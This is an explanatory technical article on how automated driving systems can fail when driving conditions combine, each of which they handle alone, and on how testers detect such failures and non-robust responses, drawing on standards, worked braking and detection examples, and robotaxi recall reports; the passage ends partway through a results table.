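# Combinations of driving conditions that defeat automated driving systems, and how sensitivity to small changes is tested

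## What counts as within capability, and what counts as a non-robust response

A car brakes in time for a pedestrian crossing a wet road by day, and for the same pedestrian, at the same speed, on a dry road at night. It hits the pedestrian when the road is wet at night.

The invented car illustrates a general difficulty in testing automated vehicles: a system may cope with several conditions one at a time but fail when they occur together. A system may also behave very differently in two almost identical situations. A test programme that varies one condition at a time in coarse steps can miss both problems. Testers look for them in different ways, so it helps to define them separately.

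An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis, at least under stated conditions. These systems occupy Levels 3 to 5 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering society. Driver assistance supports a human driver, who still does the rest of the task. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for the field, gives automatic emergency braking as an example. The car above could have either kind of system. The definitions below apply to both, but a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

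### Parameters, scenarios and specified conditions

Testers build scenarios from parameters, which are quantities or categories that describe a driving situation, such as speed, road friction, light level or a pedestrian's clothing. *Road vehicles* (2022), the test-scenario vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a pedestrian who starts to cross while a vehicle approaches at a pre-set speed. The vehicle should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian is across.

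Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, call a scenario described in words, like this example, a functional scenario. They also define two more precise levels. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as 20 to 60 km/h for the car and 3 to 8 km/h for the pedestrian. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, and only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. Because a continuous range holds infinitely many values, any test programme can cover only some of them.

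*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) writes a logical scenario as a list of intervals [aᵢ, bᵢ] and a concrete scenario as one value xᵢ from each. With n parameters, a concrete scenario is then a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the logical scenario is a box that contains all such points. This notation is compact, but the box admits every combination of values, including impossible ones, and cannot express a limit on one parameter that depends on another. Menzel and colleagues had allowed for such relations, for example that an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes, or that lane width correlates with curve radius. According to Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, practitioners did not take this up, and so the industry's scenario format, OpenSCENARIO, did not standardise it when it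 added logical scenarios.

The same gap affects the operational design domain (ODD). The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines the ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, and notes that "designed" means "specified". The ODD therefore describes what is intended, not what the vehicle can actually do. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an ODD into parameters, with their ranges, and the relations between them. They judge some of those relations "almost impossible to define beforehand", for instance where they depend on the weather. An ODD that lists rain, darkness and speeds up to 60 km/h, but no relations, includes driving at 60 km/h on a rainy night even if nobody has tried that combination.

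Capability has to be measured. Testers usually start from a baseline, an ordinary concrete scenario such as a dry road in daylight at moderate speed. They make one parameter more demanding and hold the rest constant. The most demanding value the system handles is that parameter's single-factor limit. In the opening case, where the baseline is a dry road by day, a wet road and night are each within their single-factor limits.

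"Within capability" thus applies only to changes in one value at a time from a single baseline. At a higher baseline speed, the limit on wetness may well be tighter. The definition also assumes that the system handles everything milder than the limit, which may not be true of a system that learned from examples. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a damp road and a system trained on data from dry days and wet days. The system could arbitrarily treat the damp road as entirely dry or entirely wet, so it might pass on dry and wet roads but fail on the damp one.

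### Edge cases and corner cases

In January 2020, the British Standards Institution (BSI) defined "corner case" in a way that fits the opening case almost exactly. The term meant a scenario with at least two independent parameters whose values are "each within the capabilities of the system" but together form a rare condition that strains those capabilities. The version history in BSI's *Corner case* (2020) shows that BSI dropped the reference to capability in the second version, in mid-2020. By October, the definition was a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" within a scenario. BSI kept that wording in the fifth version of its vocabulary, published in April 2023, and has since issued a sixth.

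The definition of "edge case" changed in the same way. The earliest definition in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) is a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the system's capabilities. From mid-2020, the definition is a single rare but plausible parameter value. For example, a very low sun would be an edge case, while a very low sun together with an icy road would be a corner case.

The newer wording is more practical because a tester can draw up a list of corner cases from weather and traffic records before a vehicle exists, and use the same list for every vehicle. Under the January wording, a corner case was specific to one system, so a tester had to measure that system's limits before identifying any.

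BSI removed the condition that each value be manageable alone, which is what makes these failures hard to find, since single-factor tests will not detect them. Without that condition, a blizzard with a pedestrian lying in the road is a corner case even for a system that would fail on either count, and we learn nothing about the combination from a failure there. A rare combination that the system handles easily is also a corner case. The current definition still requires rarity, which is irrelevant to the problem. A wet road at night is common in much of the world, so the opening case is probably not a corner case under the current definition. Strictly, it would have had trouble meeting the January definition too, which also required a rare condition.

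BSI's vocabulary is also not quite consistent about what has to be rare in a corner case. Under its definition of "corner case", the combination must be rare. Its note under "edge case" instead describes a corner case as a combination of rare but plausible *values*, which would exclude two common values that seldom coincide. "Failure in combination" is a clearer term for the opening case, meaning that the system fails even though every value lies within its single-factor limit. Only some failures in combination are corner cases.

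Other writers define "edge case" and "corner case" differently. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge cases*, a set of workshop slides from the Dutch research organisation TNO, adopts a usage from software engineering in which one parameter triggers the problem in an edge case and a combination of parameters triggers it in a corner case, so both terms still refer to failure. Koopman counts as an edge case anything under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) similarly treats corner cases as low-density regions of the training distribution, with fog, rain and an overexposed image among its examples. Definitions based on training data help a developer decide what data to collect, but they do not establish how the vehicle will behave. A car may still brake too late on wet nights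 even if its training data includes many of them. An assessor who reads that a system "covers corner cases" should find out whether the claim refers to the system's limits, to frequency on the road or to the training set.

### From triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

The BSI terms describe situations but not how they lead to bad outcomes. ISO 21448 provides a model of cause and effect. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a system that works as built. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software faults.

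The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness present from the design stage. It may be an insufficiency of specification, such as an incomplete specification of following distance that leaves a car too close to the vehicle ahead, or a performance insufficiency, such as the limited range of a sensor. The weakness has no effect until it is activated by a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. If the weakness is in one element, such as an object detector, the immediate result is a poor output from that element, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Alone or together with poor outputs from other elements, it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The circumstances that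 lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the low accuracy of perception is the performance insufficiency. Harm occurs only if the behaviour can hurt somebody in that situation and nobody regains control in time.

The same object can set off the chain at different points. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the example of ice plates on a truck ahead. While the ice is on the truck, it activates a weakness in sensing, and the automated car fails to adjust its distance. When the ice falls, it activates a weakness in planning, and the car may swerve, which is not necessarily hazardous.

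A triggering condition is often itself a combination. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that when a detector misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object and whatever else contributed, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. They also refine the standard by sorting scenario conditions according to whether they affect the system's inputs and whether they affect the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image without changing the consequences of failing to brake, and road friction does the reverse. In their scheme, only a condition that affects the inputs can be a triggering condition.

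Suppose, then, that darkness delays detection of the pedestrian and that water lengthens the braking distance. Darkness is the triggering condition. The wet road triggers nothing; it turns braking that was late but sufficient into a collision. An engineer who searched only the camera data for the cause would find half of it. (If reflections from the wet surface also confuse the camera, wetness acts at both points.)

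ISO also distinguishes between single-point and multiple-point functional insufficiencies. A single-point insufficiency of an element leads directly to hazardous behaviour once one or more triggering conditions activate it. A multiple-point insufficiency does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies of other elements. Both definitions allow for several triggering conditions, so a failure that requires a combination of conditions can be of either kind. A camera working alone that loses pedestrians only when it is both dark and raining has a single-point insufficiency. A car with a camera that fails in the dark and a lidar, or laser scanner, that fails in heavy rain may have a multiple-point one, because each sensor compensates for the other until darkness and rain coincide. The two kinds can look the same from outside, since both cars fail on dark, rainy nights.

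ISO 21448 also lists a lack of robustness among the causes of potentially hazardous behaviour in systems free of ISO 26262 faults. The system may lack robustness "with respect to sensor input variations", to the heuristics that merge data from several sensors, or to diverse environmental conditions. According to the standard, these causes are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. A diagnostic check for broken parts can therefore find no fault in a car whose response changes sharply with slight changes in its input. ISO 21448 does not define robustness among its own terms, and its list does not separate slight changes in sensor data from wide differences in environment.

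### The two problems stated formally

To separate them, let x be a concrete scenario and let m(x) be its safety margin, a continuous measure of how far the run was from failing, such as the metres left between the car and the pedestrian after the car stops. If the run ends in a collision, the margin is negative, and its size could be the extra distance the car would have needed to stop in time. The performance boundary is the surface in parameter space that separates scenarios with m(x) ≥ 0 from those with m(x) < 0.

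Let b be the baseline, scale each parameter so that a higher value is more demanding, and let Lᵢ be the single-factor limit of parameter i. A failure in combination is a point x for which

bᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every i, and yet m(x) < 0.

A response is non-robust when a perturbation, meaning a small and stated change from x to x′, changes the system's behaviour out of proportion to its size. In terms of the margin, |m(x′) − m(x)| is large although the distance d(x, x′) is small. Neurohr and colleagues have to assume a metric, a rule for the distance between two scenes, before they can define a continuous development of a scenario. They suggest Euclidean distance for positions, velocities and accelerations. Light level and road friction share no unit with these or with each other, so a tester has to decide how much change in one equals a given change in another before "small" has a definite meaning.

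Either problem can occur without the other. Christensen and colleagues use a toy domain with two nonnegative parameters whose sum may not exceed 2. We can treat x₁ as wetness and x₂ as darkness, with dry daylight (0, 0) as the baseline, and define the margin as m(x) = 2 − x₁ − x₂. Each parameter can rise to 2 when the other is 0, so both single-factor limits are 2. At (1.5, 1.5), both values are within their limits, but the margin is −1. Half of the square bounded by these limits consists of failures. The response is still smooth, since a change of 0.1 in either parameter changes the margin by exactly 0.1. The parameters also don't interact in the margin, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on the value of the other. Darkness reduces the margin by the same amount on a wet road as on a dry one, and a combination fails when the two reductions add up to more than 2.

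A different car might stop 8 metres short of the pedestrian when darkness is below 1 and 2 metres short when it is 1 or more, however wet the road. This car never fails, but its response is non-robust, because increasing darkness from 0.99 to 1.01 removes 6 metres of margin. This matters because another condition that reduces the margin by 3 metres, such as worn tyres, would be harmless at 0.99 but cause a collision at 1.01. A non-robust response and a failure can also occur together, if the sudden drop happens only on wet roads and takes the margin below zero.

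A change between pass and fail is poor evidence of a non-robust response. In the toy domain, moving from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) turns a pass into a failure, but the margin changes by only 0.02 because the test point lies next to the performance boundary. A tester who records only passes and failures cannot distinguish this from a large jump in the margin.

The final margin can also mislead in the opposite direction, by staying steady when the car's behaviour has changed a great deal. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that even a large lapse in braking may be harmless if it is brief and the car brakes harder afterwards to compensate. The car may then stop where it always stops. Such cases are one reason measures of sensitivity often need to cover the whole run and not only its end.

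A margin is a single number only if the same settings always produce the same run. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish the scenario a tester specifies from the one that unfolds, which is unique only if the models of everyone involved are fixed and deterministic. Christensen and colleagues include a noise term in their formal description for a similar purpose. On a real road surface, with a real camera, x may give a margin of 4 metres on one run and 3 on the next, so a difference of 1 metre between x and x′ would mean little.

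A small change in the scene should sometimes produce a large change in the car's response. Koopman compares two scenes that look much alike: a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. For the worker, it should stay stopped until the sign turns to "slow". A change in response is therefore "out of proportion" when it is larger than the difference between the two situations justifies, and to judge that, the tester must decide what the right response is in each.

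## Why conditions that are manageable singly can fail together

The car in the opening case, which fails only when the road is both wet and dark, may not have enough distance to stop, or its software may have a weakness that neither condition exposes alone. At least six mechanisms can produce this pattern, and several may operate in the same car. Testers need to tell them apart because single-factor tests reveal some of them as a shrinking safety margin but don't detect others at all.

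### A shared budget of distance and time

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. The car travels at speed v and detects the pedestrian at distance R. Its brakes act after a reaction time t, and it then brakes as hard as the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road allows. The distance left after stopping is

m = R − vt − v²/(2μg),

where g is 9.81 m/s². The car covers the distance vt before braking begins and v²/(2μg) while braking. Both distances have to fit within R, so anything that shortens R or lengthens either of the others uses up the same margin.

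In an example with invented values, a car travels at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and has a reaction time of 0.5 s. Friction is 0.8 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, and the detection range is 50 m by day and 30 m at night. The car covers 8.3 m before braking begins, then needs another 17.7 m to stop on the dry road or 35.4 m on the wet one.

| Conditions | Detection range | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
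| Dry road, day | 50 m | 26 m | 24 m |
| Wet road, day | 50 m | 44 m | 6 m |
| Dry road, night | 30 m | 26 m | 4 m |
| Wet road, night | 30 m | 44 m | −14 m |

In the last case, only 21.7 m remain for braking. The square of the car's speed when it reaches the pedestrian is v² − 2μg(R − vt), which gives an impact speed of about 37 km/h.

Friction and detection range add up exactly in this margin. Darkness removes 20 m on either surface, and water removes 17.7 m at any hour. A tester can check for an interaction by comparing the four margins:

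m(wet, night) − m(wet, day) − m(dry, night) + m(dry, day) = −14 − 6 − 4 + 24 = 0.

A sum of zero means no interaction. But if the tester scores each stop as 1 and each collision as 0, the same sum is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Water now appears to have no effect by day but to cause a collision at night. The pass/fail score shows an interaction even though the margin shows none, because the score records only the sign of the margin.

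The margins from the three successful runs predict the margin of the fourth, 6 + 4 − 24 = −14, so a tester who had measured them would expect the collision before running the test. Knowing only that the three runs passed would give the tester no reason to expect it.

The limit for each condition also depends on the others, even though their effects only add. By day, the car can stop in time on any surface with a friction coefficient above about 0.34, but at night it needs about 0.65.

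At 60 km/h, an extra 0.3 s of processing also adds 5 m to the stopping distance. With that delay, the car would still stop with about a metre to spare on a wet road by day, but it would stop about a metre too late on a dry road at night.

The model assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, the pedestrian stands still and water affects only the tyres. It also holds the speed constant, although an automated driving system may slow down. On a wet road at night, this car could stop within its detection range if it drove at 48 km/h or less.

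### When one condition changes the effect of another

Speed and friction interact in their effect on the margin because the braking distance, v²/(2μg), depends on both. Halving the friction doubles this distance, and the extra metres grow with the square of the speed.

Keep the detection range at 50 m and the reaction time at 0.5 s, and take 40 km/h on a dry road as the baseline:

| Speed | Margin on dry road | Margin on wet road | Loss due to water |
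|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 36.6 m | 28.7 m | 7.9 m |
| 70 km/h | 16.2 m | −7.9 m | 24.1 m |

Raising the speed alone reduces the stopping margin by 20.4 m, and wetting the road alone reduces it by 7.9 m. If these losses added, the car would stop on the wet road at 70 km/h with 8.3 m to spare. In fact it needs 7.9 m more than is available. A tester who extrapolated from the single-factor runs would have predicted a comfortable pass. Even with exact measurements of the margin in those runs, the tester would need to test the combination or model how braking works to find the failure.

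Whether two conditions interact also depends on what the tester measures. Water doubles the braking distance at both 40 km/h and 70 km/h, so water and speed do not interact if the outcome is the ratio of wet to dry braking distance. Metres are the natural unit for a safety margin, since the pedestrian is a certain number of metres away, and water adds more metres at 70 km/h, which is an interaction. A report that two parameters interact therefore means little unless it states which outcome was measured.

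Writers on scenarios also use "interaction" to mean something that occurs in the car's surroundings. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis developed with Volkswagen, sorts difficult environmental conditions into three types: the presence or absence of particular factors, particular behaviours of those factors, and interactions among them. A tester still has to measure the margin to find out whether the conditions' effects on the car add together.

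### Thresholds and mode switches

Driving software repeatedly turns continuous quantities into categories. A detector reports a pedestrian only if a score passes a threshold, and a planner selects one manoeuvre from a limited set. Near the point where the category switches, a small change in the input can change the output completely.

Suppose a detector reports any pedestrian with a score above 0.50, and a certain pedestrian scores 0.70 in clear daylight. Rain and dusk each lower the score by 0.12. The pedestrian scores 0.58 in either condition alone but 0.46 in both together, and so is missing from the planner's list of objects. The reductions add smoothly, as the distances did in the braking example, but the detector's output changes abruptly because the score falls below the threshold.

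Tracking can make the effect steeper. Many trackers wait for several detections before they accept an object, to avoid braking for phantoms. Let the camera supply 10 images a second, and let the tracker require three detections in a row. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the expected number of images until acceptance is

(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)).

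This gives 3.7 images when p is 0.9, 6.4 when it is 0.7, and 14 when it is 0.5. If rain and dusk each lower p by 0.2 from a starting value of 0.9, either one delays acceptance by about 0.27 s, or 4.4 m of travel at 60 km/h. Together they delay it by just over a second, or 17 m, which is almost twice the sum of the separate delays. (Successive images in a real drive resemble each other, so misses tend to come in runs and the true figures would differ.)

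A collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 is a clear example of a driverless car failing under a combination of conditions that its maker identified. An unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, hit a passenger car, and nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which Zoox completed for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h) while another vehicle pulls slowly out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops. The robotaxi could then make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan its path accordingly.

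Two days after the crash, Zoox confirmed through simulation and analysis that the problem would occur only above 40 mph. It resumed driverless service in areas where speeds stay below that, and returned to the faster Las Vegas routes after a software update. The record therefore supports the view that the failure required both the speed and the other vehicle's behaviour, but it does not show why the limit is 40 mph. The prediction software may have behaved differently above that speed, which would be a switch of the kind described here. Or it may have made the wrong prediction at lower speeds too, with enough distance left to correct it, in which case the limit would come from the shared budget. Zoox's statement of the cause mentions both the prediction and the inability to avoid the collision, which fits either explanation.

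A second Zoox recall involved a threshold at the opposite end of the speed range. In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider struck a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the system could lose track of a person lying at certain positions right next to the vehicle when the vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. Zoox considered this highly unlikely once the vehicle was in motion. A test programme that assumes low speeds are easy would probably miss this problem.

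Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a case in which its software detected a hazard but responded inadequately. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but injured no one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) defines the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane that might be impassable "on higher speed roadways".

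Waymo thus named the flood and the type of road together, and its interim remedy restricted service at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The combination plausibly caused the San Antonio failure, but the record does not establish this, because Waymo did not say that its cars would have stopped for the same water on a slower road.

### Sensing effects that arise only jointly

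Some sensor disturbances occur only when two conditions coincide. A dry road scatters light in all directions, so at night part of a car's headlight beam returns to its camera. A film of water makes the road more like a mirror, so much of the beam reflects away from the car, and oncoming headlights appear as bright streaks on the road. The same water has little such effect under an overcast daytime sky, so testing a wet road by day and a dry road at night would not reveal the streaks.

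In the braking example, a detection range of 30 m would then be too long for a wet night. If the true range were 22 m, the margin would fall from −14 m to −22 m, and the impact speed would rise from 37 to 47 km/h. Water and darkness would then interact in their effect on the margin as well, because water would shorten the detection range only at night.

Low light and movement can also combine to blur a camera image. The camera may keep its shutter open longer to collect enough light, and anything that moves across the image during that time leaves a smear. The length of the smear is the speed of that movement multiplied by the exposure time. Suppose a pedestrian's image crosses the sensor at 500 pixels per second. A 2-millisecond exposure by day smears it over 1 pixel, and a 20-millisecond exposure at night smears it over 10. A pedestrian who stands still directly ahead stays sharp at both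 exposures. A programme that tests crossing pedestrians only by day and stationary ones only at night would never produce the longer smear.

Two conditions can also do less harm together than their separate effects suggest, and still cause a failure. Suppose mist shortens a car's detection range from 50 m to 35 m by day, and darkness shortens it to 30 m in clear air. Adding the two losses predicts a range of 15 m on a misty night. If only the shorter limit mattered, the range would be 30 m. If droplets also scatter some of the headlight beam back into the camera, the actual range might be 20 m, which is still better than addition predicts. But the car needs 26 m to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road, so it can stop within its detection range in mist or darkness alone, but not in both together.

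A smoke incident in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify such effects from an incident report. An unoccupied Zoox car met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) mentions that firefighters had not marked off the scene with cones. Zoox defines the defect as a failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and does not say whether the car would have seen cones in time or stopped for them. Its account therefore does not establish that either a clear view or a row of cones would have been enough to prevent the incident.

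### Two weak elements that must both be activated

Two weaknesses that other parts of the system normally cover can cause harm together even when they are in parts that do different jobs, unlike the camera that fails in the dark and the lidar that fails in heavy rain. ISO describes a Level 2 driver assistance system for highways with one weakness in sensing the road and another in the camera that monitors the driver. The first can send the car along a wrong path, and the second can prevent the system from noticing that the driver is inattentive. Harm can occur only if the scenario contains a triggering condition for each weakness and the driver is inattentive.

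Engineers often rely on such arrangements because two independent lapses seldom coincide. The calculation can go badly wrong if one condition affects both elements. Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 5 per cent of encounters with pedestrians, and that a camera and a lidar each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians in heavy rain but only 0.1 per cent otherwise. Averaged over all weather, each sensor misses about one pedestrian in 168. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both miss the same pedestrian about once in 28,000 encounters. If the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, the true figure is

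0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0005,

or about once in 2,000. The average rates conceal a fourteenfold difference, nearly all of it from rain.

The lapse must also coincide with something that requires a response. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) represents driving as a random sequence of states in which an accident can begin only from a road hazard, such as a vehicle braking ahead. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it, and some hazards disappear without any response. With the rates used for roads between intersections, an overlooked hazard ends in late detection or an accident after an average of 0.8 s at speeds above 15 m/s and 1.6 s at speeds below. The car therefore has about half as long to recover from the same lapse in perception when driving fast. Popov and colleagues used records of human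 driving to estimate how often cars move between the states, and they model only hazards that require braking.

Two pieces of software can fail in combination, just as two sensors can. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

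The older feature had not caused this behaviour with the earlier predictions, and the new predictions led to it only because the feature commanded the car to move. The combination was within the software, so a list of driving conditions alone would not have suggested it.

Waymo changed the software so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. In November 2026, Wilson (2026) reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the regulator was investigating further cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses after the update. These may have a different cause, since correcting one pair of weaknesses does not remove other causes of the same behaviour.

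A similar Waymo recall does not support the same conclusion. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, in one set of events by passing between the cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. This wording leaves open whether both faults were necessary or either was sufficient, so the report does not establish a joint cause. The software update of June 2026 did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, and describes a new recall for which Waymo has removed its cars from freeways while it works on a remedy.

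### Feedback between the car and the scene

The mechanisms described so far could operate in a single moment, but another develops over time because what a car does now affects what it detects next. Two conditions together may determine whether an early deviation of a few centimetres dies away or grows.

Consider a simplified lane-keeping system that corrects its position at regular intervals. Each correction multiplies the car's deviation from the centre of the lane by a factor a, so deviations shrink if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose a is 0.80 in ordinary conditions, and a processing delay and a slippery road each raise it by 0.15. With either one alone, a is 0.95, and a deviation of 5 cm falls to about 2 cm after 20 corrections. With both, a is 1.10, and the same deviation grows to about 34 cm. The two increases in a simply add together, but the car's position after 20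 corrections depends on a²⁰. A tester who measured only the final position in the single-factor runs would find the car close to the centre of the lane both times.

A change in a car's position also changes what its camera can see. Suppose a car drives past a parked van, with its camera 1.8 m to the side of the van. A pedestrian waits 3 m beyond the far end of the van, standing 0.2 m further from the car's path than the side of the van. The camera can first see the pedestrian from a distance of 3 × 2.0/0.2 = 30 m. If worn lane markings lead the car to drive 0.3 m closer to the van, that distance falls by 4.5 m, to 3 × 1.7/0.2 = 25.5 m.

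At 60 km/h on a dry road by day, the car needs 26 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out as soon as the camera has a clear view, the car stops in time from the first position but about half a metre too far along from the second. Neither the worn markings nor the van would do harm here alone. Replaying recorded camera images to the software would not reveal the problem, because the recorded view does not change when the software steers differently.

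The Las Vegas collision also involved this kind of feedback. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the passenger car would proceed. The car instead stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid it. By the time the prediction error became apparent, it had already changed the robotaxi's path. Zoox described the other driver as yielding to the robotaxi, so each vehicle may have been responding to the other. It isn't clear from the article whether the robotaxi would have missed the car if it had continued straight.

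### Sparse joint coverage in training data

Systems that learn from examples can fail in a combination of conditions because they have seen too few examples of it, even when each condition is common. For example, a training set of one million images might include 30 per cent that show night, 10 per cent that show rain and 2 per cent that show a pedestrian close ahead. Each condition then appears in at least 20,000 images, but if the three occur independently, only 600 images (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000,000) show all of them together. At 10 images a second, those 600 images cover one minute of driving and perhaps a dozen different pedestrians.

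The actual number could be much lower, because separate percentages do not determine how often conditions occur together. If 30 per cent of the training set was recorded at night and 10 per cent in rain, the share recorded on rainy nights could be anything from zero to 10 per cent. It might be zero if the company did not send its cars out on rainy nights. An assessor therefore has to ask for a count of the examples recorded both at night and in rain.

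A very simple model shows why the missing examples matter. Let w be 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one, let d be 1 at night and 0 by day, and suppose the detector's score for a pedestrian has the form

s = A + Bw + Cd + Ewd.

Dry days determine A, wet days then determine B, and dry nights determine C. Only wet nights contain information about E, the interaction. If the training data include no wet nights, the model can fit them equally well whether E is zero or strongly negative, so the value of E depends on the training method. A method that favors simple models, for example, may set E to zero, which gives the right score on wet nights only if the effects of water and darkness add.

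Real detectors have millions of such coefficients or more, and they apply what they learn in one condition to others, which often helps. If rain blurs outlines at night much as it does by day, a detector that has learned to handle the blur by day may also handle it at night. This is less likely when the combination creates something absent from both conditions, such as the streaks of light on a wet road at night. Sparse data and joint sensing effects therefore tend to occur together, and a single failed test cannot show how much each contributed.

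A low joint count does not prove that sparse data caused a failure. In the braking example, the car hits the pedestrian on a wet night even though its detector performs exactly as well as on a dry night. More images of wet nights might extend the detection range, but the car would need to detect the pedestrian 14 m earlier to stop in time.

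## Setting the parameters, their ranges and the single-factor limits

A test can reveal these mechanisms only if the tester varies or records the conditions behind them. For example, if nobody records how slippery the road was, braking runs cannot show how water and darkness combine, however many are done. Testers therefore start by listing the parameters.

### Finding the parameters

The operational design domain is the obvious place to begin, since it already specifies weather, roads and speeds. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, and describe the domain as containing every factor that may affect a driving function and the possible combinations of those factors. They know of no method for defining a domain completely, so testers have to add parameters from other sources.

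In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) started with a very small domain, in which a robot vehicle with lidars and emergency braking approaches a stationary object on a dry, clear, one-way road. They then added one adverse condition at a time and considered which part of the braking task it would affect. Heavy snow may shorten the range of the lidar. Rain above 7.6 mm an hour wets the asphalt and lengthens the braking distance. Dense fog may produce reflections that the software mistakes for an object, making the robot brake unnecessarily. These are engineers' judgements made before testing, but they turn a word such as "rain" into quantities that a tester can set. One word may stand for two parameters, as with heavy snow, which also makes a road slippery.

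The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) applies the same idea to the whole driving task, for systems at Level 3 and above. It divides difficult conditions into three groups:

- Perception disturbances prevent the sensors from perceiving the surroundings correctly.
- Traffic disturbances arise from the road layout and the movements of other road users.
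- Vehicle-dynamics disturbances make the car hard to control even when it perceives and decides correctly.

Rain appears twice because it both weakens sensor signals and reduces friction. For traffic, the association lists 58 combinations of road layout, the car's own manoeuvre and another vehicle's movement, then adds disturbances from the other two groups to them.

This scheme makes it hard to overlook half of a condition such as rain, but it has gaps. The 58 combinations cover encounters between two vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists have separate lists. The association also leaves flooding out of its evaluation of vehicle dynamics, so a tester relying on that part of the framework would not have listed flooding, which swept away the Waymo car in San Antonio.

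Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong inside the system. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, studied WATonoBus, a low-speed shuttle at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They applied guidewords such as "less than intended" and "intermittent" to its software modules and identified 35 malfunctions. For object detection, they interpreted "less than intended" as a larger error in an object's reported position, which they could vary as a continuous parameter. This lets a tester study the effect of poor perception without simulating fog, but it doesn't show how much fog would cause an error of that size. The analysis also missed at least one problem found in simulation, where the shuttle could get stuck halfway across a junction.

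A more systematic way to find weaknesses in sensing is to build an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) made one ontology of things in the environment and another of the stages of perception, from receiving a signal to classifying an object. They paired the properties of each thing with each stage and asked what the worst case would be. For example, pairing an obstacle's surface material with the reflection of a laser suggests a carton that reflects very little light.

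They applied the method to a Level 3 road sweeper, using seven sources of difficulty that included pedestrians, litter, light and rain. This produced 87 triggering conditions, of which they tested 20 on a campus road:

| Result | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
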